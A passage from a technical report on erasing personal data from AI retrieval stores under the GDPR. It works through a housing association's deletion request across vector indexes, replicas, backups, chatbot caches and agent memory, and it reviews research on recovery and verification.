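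The paper's comparison is unfair to rebuilding. It gives a rebuilt index the same recovery score as soft deletion, 0.207, because it assumes the attacker copied the file before the deletion. Such a copy would defeat key rotation just as easily, a limitation stated in the paper. A rebuilt index no longer contains the deleted vector, so an attacker who gains access only after the deletion cannot invert it.

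The test labelled "hard delete" also used encryption with the key discarded. The researchers did not remove vectors from a database and then search the disk for remnants, so their score of zero doesn't show that any product's physical deletion works.

### Whether a deleted record still shapes the results

Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that even a correctly hidden record leaves a "ghost" in later search results. They deleted records from Chroma and measured how far the average of the top five results moved. The median shift was 0.152, compared with 0.041 when they deleted a similar record outside the top five. Fully rebuilding the index did not change the 0.152 figure.

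They take this to mean that rebuilding does not erase the record's influence, but the six-chunk example suggests otherwise. For a question at position 8.4, the two closest chunks are "mould" at 8 and "flooded cellar" at 10, which average 9. Without "mould", the closest are "flooded cellar" and "asthma", which average 10.5. The average moves by 1.5, even though a store that had never held Keller's chunk would return the same two results. The measure mostly detects that a record is gone, which is what erasure should achieve. The smaller shift of 0.041 is harder to explain this way and may reflect a real change in the search paths.

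Someone who ran the same search before and after could notice that a record had disappeared, but that doesn't mean the association still holds Keller's data.

### The German regulators' view

The Datenschutzkonferenz considers the contents of a retrieval store easy to delete, and it is right that the association can pick out Keller's 14 entries and remove them without affecting the other 9,986. *Ghost Vectors* addresses a different question, whether the ordinary delete command carries out that removal, and its Chroma test shows that it may not.

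The association could close this gap with little effort. The timings in *Ghost Vectors* imply that inserting 100,000 vectors into a new index takes roughly half a minute, so 10,000 should take a few seconds. The regulators' view holds for a store whose operator rebuilds or compacts the index after deleting and disposes of the old files. It is too optimistic for an operator who does nothing more once the deletion is confirmed, and for a customer of a hosted service who cannot trigger a rebuild or check that one took place.

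## Carrying out and proving a deletion

The housing association can rebuild its index in seconds, but a rebuild removes Keller's vectors from only one set of files. Replicas and backups hold other copies, and her words may also appear in a saved chatbot answer or a summary written by an AI agent. To find all of this material, the association has to record in advance where each chunk came from and what its software generated from it.

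### Before any request

Each chunk needs a lineage record, which links it to its source and to everything derived from it. For a chunk of Keller's letter about mould, the record could contain:

- the letter's number and the chunk's position in the letter
- a number for each person the chunk concerns, including people other than the sender
- the versions of the splitter and the encoder
- the numbers of any summaries, saved answers or test questions based on the chunk
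- the recipients of its vector

Some of this information can go in the chunk's identifier. Pinecone recommends identifiers such as "order1#chunk1", so that an operator can list and delete everything belonging to one order. It also suggests a separate partition, or namespace, for each user, which the operator can empty with one command. If the association did this for its tenants, emptying Keller's namespace would remove the nine chunks from her letters. The five chunks about her in neighbours' namespaces would remain, so the association would still need the list of people each chunk concerns. It should also use random numbers instead of tenants' names for namespaces and identifiers, because identifiers end up in logs that outlast the data.

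Tenants' data is easier to separate before embedding than afterwards. The Datenschutzkonferenz advises organisations to check, while preparing documents, whether they can separate the data, for example by dividing up the documents. The association could split the minutes of a residents' meeting by tenant, so that deleting one person's data doesn't affect a chunk about six others.

The association also has to set two periods: the longest time between a deletion and the next compaction, and the lifetime of a backup. The periods add up, because every backup made before compaction still contains the hidden vectors:

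day the last copy expires = day of compaction + lifetime of a backup

If a provider hosts the store, the contract should fix both periods and let the association trigger compaction itself. BayLfD notes that organisations may need a contract to ensure that the providers of their AI systems and models help them fulfil people's rights. They may need the same commitment from a database host.

### The order of work

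Take Keller's erasure request of 1 September, but suppose that her compensation claim has already ended, so the association has to keep only the instalment letter, in its restricted archive. It keeps the neighbours' letters without her details. Staff then work in this order:

1. Save the identifiers of all 14 chunks and hide the chunks from search while someone checks the exceptions. If staff deleted the metadata first, they might no longer be able to tell which vectors were Keller's.
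2. Stop the software from embedding the same letters again. If it imports new files from a document folder every night, a letter left in that folder could be back in the index by morning.
3. Delete Keller's letters from the document system, apart from the archived one, and cut her details from the neighbours' letters.
4. Delete her nine chunks with their text, metadata, keyword entries and vectors. Embed the neighbours' five edited passages and delete the old versions.
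5. Force compaction or rebuild the index on the primary copy and every replica, then delete the old files.
6. Add the deletions and edits to a list that staff will repeat after restoring any backup.
7. Clear saved answers, logs, agent memory and test questions.
8. Instruct the cloud host to do the same with its copies, and notify the analytics firm and other recipients.
9. Check the result, record it and answer Keller.

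Cutting Keller's details takes more than removing her name. The neighbour's sentence about "the woman upstairs" and her car, for example, would have to become something like "A car is blocking the entrance again." The association should edit the letter as well as the chunk, because the next import would otherwise restore the old sentence.

An edit can also change where the software splits the rest of the letter, so the safest approach is to split the whole letter again and replace all its old chunks. In this example, only the five chunks change, so the store ends up with 9,991 chunks instead of 10,000.

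The block on new imports should list document numbers as well as exact text, because a single extra space can make an exact comparison fail. Even then, a second copy of the letter could be imported under another number, for instance as an email attachment.

### 462 vectors and 42 days

The association keeps one primary copy of the index, two replicas and 30 daily snapshots. Each can contain all 14 old vectors, so there are up to 14 × (1 + 2 + 30) = 462 copies to account for. Suppose staff issue the delete command on the day Keller writes but leave compaction to run as scheduled 12 days later.

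| Date | Day | Event | Old vectors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | 0 | The database hides the 14 records | 462 |
| 13 September | 12 | Compaction removes them from the primary copy and replicas | 420 |
| 1 October | 30 | The deadline for answering Keller arrives | 168 |
| 13 October | 42 | The last snapshot containing them expires | 0 |

The total does not fall during the first 12 days, because each new snapshot copies the hidden vectors as an old one expires. On 1 October, 12 affected snapshots still exist.

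Forcing compaction would take a few seconds of computing. If staff did it on 1 September, the last affected snapshot would expire 12 days earlier, on 1 October, the day of the deadline.

The calculation is correct only if compaction works on every copy. If it fails on a replica and the association takes its snapshots from that replica, the vectors will keep entering new backups. A copy that a developer made before a software upgrade may have no expiry date, so the association has to look for such copies separately.

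### What to tell Keller, and when

The association should acknowledge the request within a day or two and estimate when it will answer. The EDPB lists this among the best practices in its erasure report, along with explaining the consequences of permanent deletion. Keller might want copies of her letters before the association deletes them, because she won't be able to get them through an access request afterward.

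By 1 October, the association should tell her that:

- it has deleted the passages from her letters and their embeddings from its live systems, and removed her details from other people's letters
- it is keeping the instalment letter in a restricted archive under tax law, with the date when it will delete the letter
- backups contain the old data until 13 October, and it will use them only for recovery and repeat the deletions if it restores one
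- it has informed the recipients of her data, whose names she can ask for
- she can complain to the regulator or go to court about the letter it has kept

It should not write that it has erased everything. The GDPR does not expressly require a second message, but a short confirmation after 13 October would let Keller know that the remaining copies are gone.

### Saved answers, logs and test questions

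A chatbot may save answers to common questions to avoid repeating a search. If it has saved "Keller in flat 12 reported mould in May", it can show that sentence to a caseworker long after the association has deleted the letter. The association can delete individual answers if it has recorded which chunks each one used. Otherwise, emptying the whole cache is simpler, and the only drawback is that the chatbot has to repeat some searches.

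The association may need some search log entries for security, but it can usually remove the caseworker's question and keep the time and the user account. Developers may also have used real letters to write test questions and expected answers. They often store these in spreadsheets or code repositories, and a repository keeps earlier versions of a file after someone edits it.

### Agent memory

Some AI assistants have a long-term memory in which a language model stores summaries and facts. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested what happens to such a memory when someone deletes a message it was built from. They gave an agent an invented secret, let the software build a summary, and deleted the original message. A control agent went through the same steps without seeing the secret. When asked one direct question, the exposed agent revealed the secret in about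 two thirds of cases, and the control agent never did.

The leak is hardly surprising, because that summary was a word-for-word copy of the messages. In a further, more informative experiment, Saleh and colleagues left only the separate parts of a code in memory, with a public rule for combining them, and three language models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. A text search for the complete code would have found nothing to delete. Recovery fell to zero when the researchers removed or rebuilt every summary that had used the deleted message, but they had a complete record of those summaries.

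Commercial chatbots have similar problems. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) removed a fact from Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it, but Copilot later used the fact again because it was still in the chat history. In Gemini, deleting the messages that mentioned Paris left replies from which a reader could infer that the user lived there.

Ohrimenko proposes recording which earlier messages the model received when it wrote each reply, and deleting every reply that depends on a deleted message. But her definition of deletion also covers merely hiding those messages from the model, so an operator would still have to remove them from storage.

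In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) combined lineage records with encryption. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write memories from those conversations. After deleting the messages that contained the secrets, they searched everything that an attacker with all the files and current keys could read.

After ordinary deletion, an attacker could still recover 70 of the 71 secrets. Giving each record its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied the secrets into summaries encrypted with other keys. With the researchers' own design, LinEra, the attacker recovered none. LinEra makes the key for a summary depend on the keys of all the texts the model saw when writing it, so destroying one message's key makes every summary based on it unreadable,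 without anyone having to find those summaries.

This protection can destroy a lot of useful memory. If someone deletes a random share *p* of the source texts, a summary written from *f* texts survives with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ᶠ. For Keller's 14 chunks, *p* is 0.14%. If an agent had written each summary from 100 randomly chosen chunks, Keller's deletion request would affect about 13% of the summaries. With four chunks per summary, it would affect about 0.6%. The real percentages would probably be lower, because her letters cover only a few subjects and would tend to appear in the same summaries.

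Ameur and colleagues found the same pattern. Deleting 1% of the messages made 73% of the memories unreadable when the model wrote them from whole sessions and earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time. Answers were also better with the smaller memories. In both cases, rewriting the lost memories from the remaining messages restored answer quality.

The association should therefore limit what an agent reads before it writes to memory, and check what the software's delete command does. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory tool, copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. In a small test, deleting the relevant memories removed all three secrets from the live memory but left all three in the files.

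### Choosing how to remove the vectors

| Method | Cost | Search quality | Typical failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical deletion by compaction | Copies the live vectors in the affected segments | Normal afterwards | Compaction doesn't start, or old files remain | Compaction log and files that staff can inspect |
| Full rebuild | Seconds for 10,000 vectors, about half a minute for 100,000 | Best | Staff rebuild from an outdated source, or old files remain | A list of everything in the new index |
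| Key destruction | About 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors | About 90% of the correct results until clean-up in one test | A copy of the key or the readable data survives | A record that someone destroyed a key |

A rebuild suits the association best because staff can compare the new index with the list of documents it should contain.

Search quality matters more when an organisation deletes a large part of its store. Culatana and Li removed 50% to 90% of an index's vectors, choosing vectors from the same region. A rebuilt index still found at least 97% of the correct results. Their repair method keeps the index available during the repair. It found 4 to 42 percentage points more of the correct results than Faiss's filter, but did not match a rebuild.

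For a large store with frequent requests, compaction within a fixed number of days is more practical than rebuilding everything each time.

If nobody can edit the backups, the association might encrypt them and make data unreadable by destroying its key. One key per tenant would not be enough, because the five chunks about Keller in neighbours' letters would be encrypted under the neighbours' keys and would stay readable after hers was destroyed. The association would have to give each letter its own key. After editing a letter to remove Keller's data, it would encrypt the new version under a new key and destroy the old one.

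### Where keys and readable copies survive

Most systems have to decrypt vectors to search them. LinEra decrypts groups of vectors and keeps them in the server's memory. After a deletion, it clears the affected keys and vectors from that memory. Processing a deletion in a store of a million objects took about 9 milliseconds, but a search took 326 milliseconds because LinEra compared the query with every vector.

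Keys and readable copies can survive in several places:

- the server's memory, and any crash report, swap file or virtual machine snapshot that captured it
- unused pages of the database that held the key
- backups of the key store, especially if the association keeps them as long as the data backups
- a hosted key service that allows customers to recover deleted keys for a while
- backups made before the association encrypted the vectors
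- the chunk text, if the association encrypted only the vectors

Chakraborttii and colleagues recommend keeping keys in a separate service or hardware module. This makes it harder to steal the keys and the index together.

An operator using LinEra cannot show that no key to the deleted data exists anywhere, contrary to what Ameur and colleagues write. Their proof assumes that the attacker did not obtain the store's secret key before the deletion, and an operator cannot prove that nobody copied it.

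### Checking the result

The quickest check is to look up the 14 old identifiers, which should return nothing, and count the remaining records. Mukkuzhi and colleagues used a stricter check. They found a query that ranked the record first, deleted the record, then ran the query again and looked for the record in the top 40 results. On hosted systems they waited two to five seconds before repeating the query, because a deletion may not take effect immediately. A soft-deleted record passes all these checks.

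A similarity probe can find copies stored under a different identifier. Staff embed each old passage and look for a stored vector that matches it almost perfectly. For a store this small, they can compare the new vector with every live one instead of relying on the index. The neighbours' edited passages will score highly because most of their wording is unchanged, so someone has to read the closest results. The probe cannot find vectors that the database has hidden.

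Staff should also question the chatbot and read its full replies, because an automated test can pass a system that is still leaking. In some of the tests by Saleh and colleagues, a model revealed the secret but the scoring program missed it because the reply was not in the expected format.

To find hidden vectors, staff have to inspect the storage files. At 32-bit precision, the first eight numbers of a vector take up 32 bytes, and staff can search the raw files for that exact sequence. A match almost certainly means the vector is still there. Finding no match is weaker evidence of deletion, because the database may have compressed, encrypted or rearranged the numbers. Customers of a hosted service usually can't run this check.

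These checks require staff to keep Keller's old passages and vectors a little longer, which creates another copy to delete. The association can avoid this in routine tests by planting an invented letter with a unique number, deleting it in the usual way and searching every system for the number. Ameur and colleagues tested their systems this way. Such a test checks the procedure but can't confirm that staff found all of Keller's chunks.

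### A restore test

To test its backups, the association should restore a snapshot from August on an isolated machine, repeat the recorded deletions and look for Keller's data. A Danish questionnaire for inspection visits, *Spørgeskema i forbindelse med tilsynsbesøg*, asks how an organisation prevents deleted data from returning after a restore, and how it protects the integrity of the deletion logs it must replay.

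The association must keep that log outside the system it restores. If the log were in the same database, restoring the August snapshot would also restore the August log, which has no entry for Keller. The log needs document numbers as well as chunk identifiers, because software may assign new identifiers when it embeds a letter again. It must also include the edits to the neighbours' letters, or the five old passages will come back.

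The log needs only random document and chunk numbers, the action, the time and the result, not Keller's name or the deleted text. These entries are still personal data for the association, so the log needs its own retention period, which must run at least until the last affected snapshot expires on 13 October.

### What a signed log proves

A digital signature shows who signed a log and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the entries are true. In the method proposed by Chakraborttii and colleagues, the software signs a code calculated from the user's number, the old and new key periods and the time. None of these describes the contents of the storage files, so an operator could produce a valid signature without deleting anything.

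Culatana and Li's certificates contain more evidence, including a code for the list of deleted vectors and codes for the steps of sampled searches. An independent program can recalculate the codes and check that none of those searches used a deleted vector. But the method assumes that the operator is honest but may have faulty software. A dishonest operator could forge the search records. A deleted vector may also remain on the disk even if no search uses it.

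A regulator would learn more from a signed log if it came with the restore test results, the list of documents in the rebuilt index and the dates on which old snapshots expired, because each can expose mistakes in the others.

### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The nightly import embeds a letter again | Its document number reappears, or a similarity probe finds an exact match under a new identifier |
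| Staff miss a neighbour's letter | A search for complaints about parking still returns a passage about Keller |
| Staff edit a passage but leave its old vector | Embedding the stored text again gives a different vector from the one in the index |
| Compaction never starts | The number of hidden records does not fall, and the old bytes stay in the file |
| A replica misses the deletion | The same query gives different results on different servers |
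| Staff restore a backup without repeating the deletions | The record count rises and old identifiers return results |
| The chatbot uses a saved answer or agent memory | It mentions Keller although the document search finds nothing about her |
| A backup contains a destroyed key | Staff can still decrypt an old snapshot during a restore test |

If the association discovers one of these failures after answering Keller, it has to repeat the deletion and correct what it told her. It also has to find out whether anyone saw or copied the data in the meantime, because that could be a data breach.
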